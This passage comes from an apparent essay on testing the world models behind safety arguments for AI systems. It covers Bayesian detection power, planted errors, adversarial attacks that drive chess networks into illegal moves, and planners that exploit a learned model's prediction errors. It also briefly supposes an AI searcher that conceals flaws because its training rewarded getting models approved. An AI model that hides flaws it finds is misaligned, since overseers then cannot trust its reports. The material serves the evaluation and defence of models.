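Suppose that before any search, the robot's owner thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has a consequential mismatch. Call this prior probability p and the detection power d. A flawed model passes with probability 1 − d, and a model without such a flaw always passes, if the testers raise no false alarms. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model which has passed is flawed is

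p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

If a flaw has probability p = 0.3 before the search, and the search would find an existing flaw with probability d = 0.9, a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. The 2,000 random tests would miss a rare puddle 82% of the time, so for a flaw of that kind d is only 0.18, and a clean result lowers the probability from 30% to about 26%.

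The result also depends on the prior, as the following figures show.

| Detection power | Prior 10% | Prior 30% | Prior 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 54% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |

An owner who starts with a 70% suspicion of a flaw still has a 19% suspicion after a search with 90% power finds nothing. For a new kind of model in an unfamiliar setting, 70% might be the more sensible starting point. Mayo would leave out the prior and report only how severe the test was. That avoids an argument about the prior, but the owner still has to decide whether to run the robot, and that decision depends on how likely a flaw was before the search.

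Repeating the search helps if the second search can find errors the first one missed. Two independent searches with 90% power each have 99% power together, so if both find nothing, the probability that the model has errors falls from 30% to 0.4%. If the second search would miss exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at 4%, the same as after one search.

### Measuring detection power with planted errors

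One way to get the 90% figure is to plant errors in the model and see how many the searchers find. Suppose an evaluator has measured the friction on a painted strip of floor as 0.3. She can make a copy of the model that sets it to 0.4 and give the copy to the searchers without telling them what she changed. They then search it as they would any other model. If they report that the robot overshoots on the painted strip, they have found the planted error.

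Suppose the evaluator plants 20 errors and the searchers find 18. The estimated power is 90%, but with only 20 errors, the exact 95% binomial interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A clean search of the real model would reduce a 30% suspicion to about 12% if the power is 68%, and to about 0.5% if it is 99%. The interval also assumes that the searchers find or miss each planted error independently. If ten of the 20 involve paint, a searcher who thinks of paint will find all ten, so the effective sample is smaller than 20.

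Real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. The builders have already tested their model, so the real errors still in it are ones their tests missed, whereas those tests might have caught some of the planted errors. Suppose the builders' routine checks would have caught ten of the 20 planted errors, and the searchers found all ten of those and eight of the other ten. The estimated share of errors that the search finds, among those the checks miss, is then 80%, with an interval from 44% to 97%.

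People can also plant only the errors they can imagine. It is easy to change a number in a copy of the model, but hard to plant the omission of a variable that nobody has thought of. An alteration may also leave traces, such as a value with fewer decimal places than its neighbours, which let searchers spot it without testing the floor. For more realistic examples, evaluators can restore old versions of the model whose errors went unnoticed until something went wrong, and give them to searchers who don't know what happened.

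Another approach borrows a technique that ecologists use to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Here, two teams search the same model for errors without communicating. Suppose team A finds 12 errors, team B finds 10, and eight are the same. Team A found eight of team B's 10, so its detection rate is about 80%. If its 12 errors are 80% of the total, the model has about 15. Together the teams found 14 different errors, so about one remains.

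This method, called capture and recapture, underestimates the number of errors when some are easy for every team to find and others are hard for every team. If a model has ten errors that each team has a 90% chance of finding and ten that neither team can find, each team will find about nine, and about eight of those will be the same. The estimated total is then about ten, half the true number. The method also can't be used when neither search finds an error, because there is nothing to compare.

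Experiments on learned models give some idea of realistic detection rates. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, looked for starting conditions under which a neural network badly mispredicts a simulated block-pushing task. Each search could try 64 of 12,016 candidates. Random choice found an error above a fixed threshold in 10.9% of searches, a standard optimisation method in 40.6%, and the paper's own method, BasinLens, in 54.7%. If those rates carried over to the owner's model, a BasinLens search that found no error would reduce a 30% suspicion to only about 16%, and a random search that found none would reduce it to 28%. The rates come from one model and one threshold, but they suggest that a 90% detection rate is hard to reach with a small search.

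A directed search can do worse than a random one. For one of their chess programs, Balogh and Jelasity report that an attacker who always chose the legal move to which the program assigned the lowest probability forced an illegal reply in 52% of attempts, while random legal moves did so in 67%. The detection power of each adversarial strategy should therefore be measured separately, whatever the reasoning behind it.

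### From a surprising result to a confirmed mismatch

Finding a wrong prediction shows that the model can fail, but not how often it does. The 54.7% for BasinLens is the share of searches that succeeded, not a failure rate. Shi and colleagues point out that a valid input may be uncommon in practice.

The case must be physically possible. A tester with a simulator can set the friction to zero or feed the controller readings that no real sensor would produce, but the owner learns nothing about real floors from the resulting crash. But somebody has to decide what is possible, and that person may share the model's mistakes. If the rules of the search exclude water in the loading bay because the roof is supposed to be sound, nobody will discover a leak. It seems safer to exclude only cases that break well-established physics or fall outside the declared envelope, and to let the searchers challenge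 the envelope.

The result must also reproduce, because a search selects extreme results and some results are extreme by chance. Suppose a probabilistic model correctly gives each stop a 1% chance of running long, and testers try 1,000 floor settings with ten stops on each. On average, about four settings will show two or more long stops by chance. The testers need to run fresh stops on those settings before they report anything, as Shi and colleagues re-run their worst cases with new random seeds.

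A rough calculation shows that repeating a test can make a reported flaw much more certain. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being flawed, and a search detects 90% of flawed models but also raises a false alarm for 5% of models without a flaw. If the search reports a wrong prediction, the probability of a flaw rises to about 89%. If a second test with its own independent 5% chance of a false alarm confirms the result, the probability exceeds 99%. A failure that never recurs is harder to judge. Popper didn't count isolated, irreproducible events as refutations, which is reasonable for a scientific theory. But if a robot once hit a shelf for no known reason, its owner would do better to leave the question open than to dismiss it.

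Repetition doesn't help if every test uses the same faulty instrument. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a prediction always follows from a hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, conditions and everything else involved, so a failed prediction shows that there is an error somewhere but not where it is. The robot that took 1.56 m to stop may have been on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.29, or it may have been travelling at 3.5 m/s while its speedometer showed 3 m/s.

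Bayesians deal with this by giving each assumption its own prior probability and seeing which ones fall most after the failure. Mayo objects that people can adjust those priors to blame whichever assumption they like. She prefers to test each suspect assumption with a separate experiment. Her example is kuru, a fatal brain disease that spread among the Fore people of New Guinea through funeral cannibalism. Biologists had held that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, but this one appeared to be pure protein. Boiling and ultraviolet light, which destroy viruses and bacteria, left the agent infectious, while substances that destroy proteins disabled it. These results were evidence against saving the old assumption by supposing that some nucleic acid had escaped detection.

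The robot's testers need an experiment of that kind. Timing the robot over a measured 10 m will separate the two explanations, because the run takes 3.3 seconds at 3 m/s and 2.9 seconds at 3.5 m/s. Braking from other speeds won't separate them if the speedometer always reads a seventh too low, because every stop would be 36% longer under either explanation.

Finding the faulty part doesn't always clear the model. The model may be fine if the speedometer belongs to the testers. But if it belongs to the robot and the proof assumes that it reads correctly, the mismatch matters, because the robot will hit things in use for the same reason. Builders have a motive to blame the test equipment, so it helps to agree beforehand which checks would clear the model, and to count every unexplained mismatch against it until somebody has done those checks.

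### Searchers who share the model's blind spots

A model's builders know it best, but they are badly placed to notice what they left out. If they had thought of wet floors, they would have included them. Outsiders can miss the same things, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on some of the same inputs. An AI system can try many more cases than a person, but it may have no more reason than the builders to try a wet floor if its developers trained it on the same records as the model and those records contain none.

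Shared blind spots limit what repeated searches can show. If one in ten possible flaws is of a kind that no available searcher would think of, an initial 30% probability that the model is flawed can never fall below about 4%, however many searches find nothing. Planted errors won't reveal this minimum, because the people who plant them have the same blind spots. Searchers with different training, data and instruments can lower it, so a cleaner who has worked in the warehouse for ten years may be more useful than a second verification engineer.

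Searchers may also benefit if the model passes. If a company pays its testers, and finding a mismatch would delay the product by a year, they may stop early or explain a bad result away. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of finding a mismatch if one exists, but would keep quiet about half of those it finds. It would then have a 45% chance of reporting one, and a clean report would lower a 30% suspicion that a mismatch exists to only about 19%. Planted errors measure effort, but they reveal concealment only if the team can't tell them from real ones. The same concern applies to an AI searcher if its training rewarded it for getting models approved.

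Mayo describes a case of this kind in medicine. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University that used a statistical model to choose their chemotherapy. The model seemed to do well on held-out samples. A student later revealed that its developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted best. When statisticians at another cancer centre repeated the analysis with training and test data properly separated, the predictions were no better than chance. The developers dismissed that result because the statisticians hadn't followed their method.

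The remedies are mostly organisational. The owner can pay searchers for each confirmed find instead of for a finished report, and can let someone with no stake in the launch decide what counts as a find. Searchers can register each search before starting it and publish all the results, so that nobody can run twenty searches and report only one. Paying per find encourages many small finds of the same kind, but higher payments for new kinds of failure would partly correct that.

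### Repairs that fit one searcher

When the searcher finds an error, the builders fix it and the searcher tries again. Suppose the model has ten consequential errors, and this searcher can find only seven of them. After those seven are fixed, the searcher finds nothing, but three errors remain. Its detection power is now zero, so a power of 90% measured before the repairs no longer applies.

Repeating the failed cases is an even weaker test. A model that has stored the measured stopping distances is bound to pass, so by Mayo's minimal rule this is no test at all. Mayo accepts some reuse of data. For example, a count of the people in a room is evidence of how many there are. Similarly, a measurement on a wet floor is good evidence about that floor's friction, but it can't show whether the repaired model also works on oil or frost.

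The kind of repair the builders make therefore matters. They could record that μ is 0.2 at five places in the loading bay, or they could add water to the model as a variable, which yields predictions about every wet floor, including ones nobody has tested. The second repair is easier to refute, so passing tests supports it more strongly. Evaluators can tell which repair the builders made by withholding some of the wrong predictions they found. If the builders learn about five slippery places and the repaired model also predicts the stops at five others, they have probably represented water. If the model fails at the other five, they have only recorded the places they were told about.

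The withheld finds come from the same searcher, so they can't include the three errors that this searcher always misses. The owner needs a new team that took no part in the repairs to look for those errors, and a new set of planted errors to measure what that team can find.

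## Experiments in games whose rules are known

The rules of a board game determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a computer can check thousands of predictions without measurement errors, such as those from a faulty speedometer, affecting the results. Researchers can take a model with a known flaw, run several kinds of test on it, and see which of them find the flaw.

### Rules written as program code

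A language model can write the rules of a game as a computer program, which a planner can then use to look ahead. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) counts such a program as correct if it reproduces every recorded move in a set of examples. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. They noted that the planner avoids illegal moves only if the program is correct. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) states that good play also requires a correct program.

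In a July 2026 preprint, Aguilar Martín asked whether a program that passes this kind of check is good enough to plan with. A language model from the GPT-5.4 family received the rules of a game and about 40 sample games of random legal moves, and wrote a program to predict the result of each move. A trusted program with the true rules replayed the sample games, and the language model received a report of each disagreement between the two programs so that it could correct its code. The pipeline accepted the program once it correctly predicted the result of every move in the sample. A planner using the accepted program then played against the same kind of planner using the true rules.

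The check worked on most games. Aguilar Martín tried it on four-in-a-row on a 6×6 board, a small chess-like game called army5x5a, and an abstract game called Trike, with two sizes of language model and five attempts for each. Programs that passed the check were also almost perfectly accurate on the positions the planner visited. On average, their accuracy there was at most 0.2 percentage points lower than on the random games.

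Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely. Aguilar Martín compared one accepted program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and on all 16,167 moves between them, and found no mismatch in anything the planner uses. The program did list legal moves in 880 positions where the game was already over, but the planner never uses the move list there. The other games are too large for a complete check. Trike, for example, has more than three million reachable positions on one modest board.

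Poker also gave a null result. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, a player can face only 12 distinguishable situations, and 80 random games have at most a 0.3% chance of missing any of them. Leduc poker is larger and gets complicated when players keep raising. Random players do that more often than competent ones, so random games covered nearly every situation that competent play reached.

Random games seem to work as a check because a rule that matters to a planner usually also affects random play. Aguilar Martín tried six extra rules in Connect Four and army5x5a. Those with a strong effect on competent play decided at least 12% of random games. At 12%, the chance that a rule would decide none of 40 random games is about 0.6%. One rule decided no random games, but it made no difference to competent play either. Six rules are a small sample, and a seventh rule, used in the next experiment,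 did not fit this pattern.

### A tie-break that random games seldom reach

In army5x5a, each side tries to capture the other's general, and play stops after 100 moves. Random players usually lose a general early, so only 3% of their games reach the limit, compared with 43% of games between planners. Aguilar Martín added a tie-break that awards games reaching the limit to the player with more pieces. The original rules declare these games a draw.

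The tie-break decides 2.5% of random games and, according to the preprint, about half of competent ones. The second figure looks too high, because only 43% and 28% of competent games reached the limit in two of the preprint's measurements. Still, the rule clearly decides a much larger share of competent games than of random ones.

Aguilar Martín then left the tie-break out of the rules given to the language model. The formula for missing a rare situation, (1 − r)ᴺ, gives a chance of about 36% that 40 random games include no win by tie-break. When that happens, a program without the rule can pass the check perfectly. In 20 attempts, ten samples included such a win, and none of the resulting programs passed. Nine of the other ten programs passed.

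To measure the effect of the omission, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that was correct except for the missing tie-break. A planner using it had a win rate of 0.404 against a planner with the true rules, counting each draw as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the rate was 0.495. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and their 95% intervals (0.384 to 0.424 and 0.475 to 0.515) don't overlap. With the nine accepted programs from the language model, the planner's win rate was lower still, at 0.345, possibly because those programs contained other small errors.

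An average accuracy score would not have revealed the problem. Programs without the tie-break agreed with the true rules on at least 98% of the positions the planner visited, because few of those positions were at the move limit with unequal pieces.

The missing rule reduces performance in play by 0.495 − 0.404, or 0.091. A check with 40 random games has a 0.36 chance of missing the omission, so the expected loss is 0.091 × 0.36, or about 0.033. With 200 games, the expected loss is about 0.0005. These are averages over checks that catch the omission and checks that miss it, so someone whose accepted program lacks the rule faces the full loss of 0.091.

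In the product, an omission also counts as harmless once the check has caught it, which assumes that somebody can repair the program. In 120 runs, the language models received 40 to 200 games at the start and new games after each failed attempt, but all 120 programs still lacked the tie-break. Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error reports had never shown the expected results. After this was fixed, the programs from another 12 runs all lacked the rule too. When the written rules included the tie-break, the language model coded it correctly on the first attempt. Two other families of language models also failed to recover the rule from examples in a few trials, but Aguilar Martín leaves open whether stronger models could.

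The preprint also proves that a flawed program can't lower a planner's win rate by more than the probability that the planner consults it, at least once in a game, about something it gets wrong. This includes consultations about moves the planner only imagines as well as those it plays. If a planner plays the same game twice with the same random numbers, once with the true rules and once with the flawed program, it receives the same answers and makes the same moves until the first such consultation. The flaw can therefore change the result only in games where one occurs.

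The same argument would apply to a robot, with collisions in place of lost games. If the planner almost never uses the model's predictions about wet floors, errors in those predictions can add almost nothing to the probability of a collision. The owner would have to know which parts of the model are wrong to use this bound.

### The Beacon game

When players can't see everything, a program also has to work out what might be hidden, such as an opponent's cards. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show how completely random checks can miss an error in this part of a program. Both the game and the flawed program are hand-made, so the example shows that such a failure is possible, not that language models often produce it.

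Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. They take turns until each has made eight moves. A player of type 0 must play 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and a player of type 1 must play 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Any other move loses at once. After the 16 moves, each player guesses the other's type. If only one player guesses right, that player wins, and otherwise the game is a draw. A first move that doesn't lose reveals the player's type, so two players who reason correctly always guess right and draw.

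The flawed program is correct until the final round, when it reports the opposite of the opponent's real type. A random player has a one in two chance of making each move safely, so a random game reaches the final round with probability 1/2¹⁶, or one in 65,536. The check used 2,000 random games, so there was a 97% chance that none would reach the final round. It compared 8,156 of the program's inferences with the truth and found no mismatches. The planner using the program then lost all 1,200 of its games against a planner with the true rules.

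As with the robot's rare puddles, the error's frequency in the tests is a poor guide to its frequency in use. It appears in only about 0.0015% of random games but in every competently played one.

Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between planners that used the true rules. Competent players always reach the final round, so the check now found 4 mismatches among 8,190 inferences. Because the check required perfect accuracy, it rejected the program, which was still right 99.95% of the time. A check that required 99.9% would have accepted it.

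The planners in that game used the true rules because a planner relying on a flawed program might avoid the positions where the program is wrong. The repaired check still covers only the chosen planner's play, and another competent planner might reach different positions.

A bounded search also exposed the flaw, without assuming anything about how competent players behave. It followed the true rules through the possible games, always extending the deepest unfinished one, and compared the program's inferences with the truth at each position. It rejected the program after 17 positions and 34 inferences.

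Beacon is unusually easy to search because only one move at each turn is safe, and the other ends the game. If both moves were safe at every turn, there would be 65,536 possible sequences of 16 moves, and a search might have to go through nearly all of them to find an error that appears after only one. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there would be about 4 × 10²³ sequences. A bounded search that finds no mismatch proves there is none only if it has covered every reachable position, as the check of tic-tac-toe did. Otherwise, there may be an error in a position it didn't reach.

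Testing more cases doesn't help if the check never uses the faulty part of the program. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the instructions left out which square was hidden, the language model wrote a program that predicted the result of every move correctly but gave the right view of the board in only 2% of cases. The program still passed because the check compared only the results of moves.

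### Networks that learn the rules from examples

Developers can train a neural network on recorded sequences and hope it learns the rules, instead of writing them as code. Earlier researchers tested such networks by counting how often the predicted next move was legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed why a high count can be weak evidence that a network has learned the rules.

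Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same position and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the network recognises continuations that are legal in only one of them. Both tests assume that the true rules form a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They also need a probability cut-off above which a continuation counts as allowed.

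In the main experiment, networks learned from millions of sequences of turns in Manhattan taxi journeys, then gave directions between new pairs of places. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and one network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Yet that network passed the compression test for only 10% of the sampled states. A network trained on random walks passed it for 50%, although it had scored 100% on a version of the test limited to one turn ahead.

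Vafa and colleagues then forced the networks to take detours. When they replaced 1% of the turns in a journey with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%. When they instead used the legal turn that the network considered least likely, the share was 66%, so this first attempt at an adversary was hardly more effective than random detours. With 1% random detours, the network trained on random walks still gave valid routes 99% of the time.

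Two networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. With random detours at 10% of moves, a network trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, while one trained on synthetic games completed 97%. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little evidence about many of the rules.

### An adversary that plays legal chess

In February 2026, Balogh and Jelasity used this kind of detour to search systematically for violations of their soundness standard, which requires a network to always pick a legal move if one exists. They chose this standard partly because theory rules out learning from examples alone to produce every legal sequence and no illegal ones.

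A verification model is sound only if the outcomes it allows include everything that can really happen. A chess network that always picked one legal move would meet Balogh and Jelasity's definition of soundness, but it would be unsound as a verification model because it would exclude every other legal move an opponent might make. Their experiments are therefore evidence about how well different searches find errors, not about whether such networks could support a safety proof.

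The researchers trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games, and the others contained games by people or chess engines. On games kept out of training, the networks trained on the largest collections picked legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

In each test, the adversary played White and the network played Black, starting from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the network's training data. The adversary could make only legal moves, and it succeeded if the network replied illegally or declared the game over too early. Balogh and Jelasity compared five ways of choosing White's moves:

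- The mildest plays the legal move that the network itself considers most likely. This mostly lets the network continue the game in its own way, while correcting any illegal moves for White.
- Another picks legal moves at random.
- The method from Vafa and colleagues picks the legal move that the network considers least likely.
- A fourth uses a small classifier that reads the board position from the network's internal activity, and picks the move that causes the largest error in that reading.
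- The strongest looks one reply ahead. For each legal move, it finds the illegal reply to which the network would assign the highest probability, and it plays the move for which that probability is greatest.

The table gives the share of games in which each method succeeded against two of the networks, one trained on 10 million random games and the other on 16 million games between people. In the last column, the second network started from 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening.

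| White's move | Random-game network | Human-game network, familiar opening | Human-game network, random opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's most likely legal move | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Random legal move | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| Network's least likely legal move | 52% | about 7% | 37% |
| Largest error in the board reading | 54% | about 6% | 25% |
| Highest probability of an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% | 86% |

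None of the 24 networks was sound. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more with a different architecture, LLaMA, and the strongest attack succeeded in at least 64% of games against each.

The random-game network's measured failure rate depends heavily on the test. On unseen games, 99.86% of its moves were legal. If errors were independent, about 13% of 97-move sequences would still contain an illegal move. The attack success rate was 17% when White played the network's preferred moves and 97% under the strongest attack. An evaluator who used only the mildest method would have found the network unsound but would have had little idea how easily an opponent could make it fail.

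The 97% counts two kinds of error, which may matter differently to a user. In about half of the successful attacks, the network wrongly indicated that the game was over, and it picked an illegal move in only 44.5% of all games. This distinction explains why, in the table, the human-game network's own preferred moves caused more failures than random ones. Most of those failures were false endings. People often resign before checkmate, so many of the games the network learned from stop early.

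The network trained on human games seemed fairly robust until games began in unfamiliar positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that it had learned to predict good moves, not just legal ones, which kept play close to the games in its training data. Tests that used openings from that data therefore overstated its robustness, even when an adversary chose the later moves.

Many networks also became unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest game in any training set. An owner could exclude longer games from the declared envelope, but only if somebody had noticed the limit.

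Checking whether the board position could be read from inside a network was a poor test of its moves. In one training method, the network learned to pick moves and report the board position at the same time. After 10 million random games, its board reports were essentially perfect, yet the strongest attack still succeeded 98% of the time. The evidence suggests that most of the networks made little use of the readable board position when choosing moves.

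The strongest attack was also slow, taking about 29 seconds a game on one processor against the random-game network, compared with about one second for random moves. Random moves cause a failure in two games out of three, so an evaluator who only wanted to refute soundness could do it faster with them. The slower search is worthwhile when failures are rarer, or when the evaluator wants to know what a determined opponent could achieve.

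### What changes when nobody knows the rules

The strongest chess attack works because it has a complete list of illegal replies, so it can search for moves that make one of them likely before the network has made any mistake. Someone testing the warehouse robot has no such list. She can check where the model is uncertain or where two models disagree, but these checks won't find a wet floor that both models confidently treat as dry.

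Both successful checks in Beacon also relied on the true rules. The bounded search followed the real tree of possible games, and planners that already had a correct model produced the competent game. In the real world, evaluators don't have a correct model. A planner using the flawed program would also have exposed the error in Beacon, because it plays safely until its final guess. With a robot, however, that test would have to take place in the real world.

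Nobody is harmed by losing 1,200 games of Beacon, or by playing thousands more to measure how much the missing tie-break hurts play. Aguilar Martín could calculate the chance of missing that rule because he knew what he had left out and could count how often it decided random games. An owner whose model lacks something nobody has thought of can't fill in the formula, because they don't know how often the omission matters or how much harm it does.

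## Searches against learned simulators

Nobody has a complete set of rules for how a cloth folds or a block slides when a robot pushes it, so developers often train a neural network on recordings of actions and their results to predict what will happen next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that such a model may be good enough for ranking controllers but still unsafe for optimising one, because the optimiser can exploit the model's errors.

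Researchers usually study those errors by comparing the learned model with a conventional simulator, which engineers program from physical equations. The simulator serves the same purpose as the true rules did in the board games. It can start from any position and execute any sequence of actions, so testing a prediction takes only computing time, even when the prediction is wrong.

### How planning becomes an adversarial search

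In the experiments below, a planner typically receives an image of the current scene and an image of the goal. The learned model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the latent states that a sequence of actions would lead to. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), the planner tries to minimize the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal's state.

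Many planners look for a low cost with the cross-entropy method, which *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes as a loop:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
2. Use the model to predict the cost of each sequence.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest predicted costs.
4. Refit the distribution to the ones kept, and draw the next batch from it.

The plan is the mean of the final distribution. The model scores 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 for a single plan.

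A sequence can survive the third step because it is good or because the model wrongly predicts that it is, and the fourth step then produces more sequences like it. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner draws 300 routes, and three of them cross the wet loading bay, which the model treats as dry. The model predicts that all three are fast, so they are among the 30 that the planner keeps. If the next batch resembles those 30, about 30 of its 300 routes cross the bay. If those take all 30 places, every route from then on crosses the bay, and the share of routes with the error has risen from 1% to 100% in two rounds, even though the planner was not set up to look for errors in the model.

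The problem gets worse as the search goes on. The predicted cost of a candidate is c + e, where c is the true cost and e is the model's error. If c and e vary independently among the candidates, with normal distributions and variances V_c and V_e, then a candidate whose predicted cost is one unit lower than another's has a true cost that is lower by V_c/(V_c + V_e) on average. In the first rounds the candidates lead to very different places, so V_c is large and the ranking is mostly right. Later the candidates all lead to similar places, and V_c shrinks. Unless V_e shrinks as fast, the model's errors come to be the main factor in which candidate the planner chooses.

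### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect by executing the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round. In their main example, a task called Wall, an agent has to reach a goal by going through a door between two rooms. The learned model was DINO-WM, which other researchers had published.

The share of the 148 problems that the plan solved rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the plan's cost in the simulator started to rise after round 11. The planner had a working plan for 122 of the problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52%).

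Tian and colleagues also executed 50 of the candidates from a single round to see how well the predicted ranking still matched the true one. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. In the simple formula above, that would mean that V_e had grown from about a fifth of V_c to more than V_c.

They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Some used a second planner, MPPI, which averages all the candidates and gives more weight to those with low predicted costs. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

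Chance probably accounts for part of these percentages. A plan that only just reaches the goal may succeed in one round and fail in the next without any trend, and the measure counts a problem as lost if any earlier plan solved it and the final plan did not. On the Cube task, where a robot arm moves a cube, the final plan lost 16% of the problems, but the success rate fell only from 68% to 64%. The drop on Wall is too large and too steady to dismiss as chance.

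One remedy is to forbid actions outside the range in the training data, which amounts to enforcing a declared envelope. On Wall this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On Cube the share stayed at 16%, because 97% of the actions were already within that range. The planner had combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted, which no limit on single actions can rule out.

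Tian and colleagues tested whether the model's own output could reveal which plans would fail. They tried several warning scores and calculated how often each ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The predicted cost did so 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, and the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing. The best of the other scores based on the prediction reached 63%. The planner selected every one of these plans because its prediction looked like success, so the prediction can't reliably separate the failing plans from the working ones. For a verification model, a prediction that seems normal, with a low cost and a familiar final state, is therefore very weak evidence that the plan is safe.

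The trouble on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on validation data was normal. Testing on more held-out cases from the same recordings would not have exposed the mistake, because they have the same wrong positions. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions with the simulator and trained the model further, the planner's final plans solved 82% of the problems and lost only 5%.

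A test's result depends on how hard the planner searches. An evaluator who stopped at 11 rounds would have measured a success rate of 56% on Wall, twice the rate after 60 rounds. Evaluators should therefore generate the plans they test with a search at least as long as the one the system will use, and repeat the tests whenever the system gets a faster planner.

The problem often doesn't show up in benchmarks because the agent can stop, look and plan again. When the ordinary planner could plan a second time, with each search limited to 10 rounds, it solved 88% of the Wall problems. Replanning works in a simulated room, where an agent that goes the wrong way can turn round, but it is too late once the warehouse robot has hit somebody.

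### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also propose a repair that leaves the model unchanged. They train a small second network on the recorded data to infer the actions that connect two successive states. During planning, this network infers the actions from the predicted states. If these differ from the planned actions, the planner adds a penalty to the predicted cost. They call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

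A simplified version of the Wall error shows how it can work. Suppose a plan contains actions that add up to 10, and the model predicts that the agent will move 10 units. In the recorded images, actions that add up to 5 move the agent 10 units. The second network therefore infers actions that add up to 5, and the mismatch with the planned 10 counts against the plan.

The models in these experiments predict one state for every five actions. The check compares the sum of those five actions, which on some tasks can be worked out from the states before and after them. The individual actions can't be, because many sets of five lead to the same place. On a navigation task called TwoRoom, a network predicted the sum almost perfectly (R² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but its predictions of single actions were no better than guessing their average.

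The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan. If the model prefers a bad plan to a good one, the planner will still choose the good one when the bad plan's extra penalty is larger than the model's mistaken preference. The table shows the success rates of the final plans with and without the check, ordered by how many problems the planner had lost. CEM stands for the cross-entropy method, and LeWM and JEPA-WM are two other published models.

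| Model, task and planner | Solved problems lost | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
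| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check raised the success rate in all seven combinations with heavy losses, and five of those gains were statistically significant. Where planning time was measured, the check increased it by between 0.2% and 3.1%. On Wall, the check also did better than penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed, a method that had a 61% success rate. In the six combinations with few losses, the check produced no significant gain, and the success rate fell in five of them. Users therefore have to execute plans before they can tell whether the check is worth using.

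The check is useful in a safety argument, but only as a filter. On Wall, the final plan still failed on 10% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The second network is also trained on the same recordings as the model. If none of those recordings shows a wet floor, the predicted stop and the planned braking may agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### Searching the starting conditions

A planner mostly exposes errors that make an action look better than it is, but other errors can matter too. On the Wall task, Shi and colleagues picked out 900 starting conditions for inspection and found 92 from which the simulated agent goes through the opening while DINO-WM predicts that it will stay on its own side. A planner with the goal of reaching the other room would not exploit this error, but the error would be dangerous if the safety claim were that the agent never leaves its room.

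Their search method, BasinLens, looks for large prediction errors in either direction. In the main experiment, LeWM predicts what happens when an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal. A starting condition consists of six coordinates, two each for the agent, the block and the goal. Each coordinate has five possible values, which gives 15,625 combinations. Excluding those that put the block too close to the agent or the goal leaves 12,016. All of these are ordinary starting conditions in the simulator, so the search can't succeed by giving the model an impossible one.

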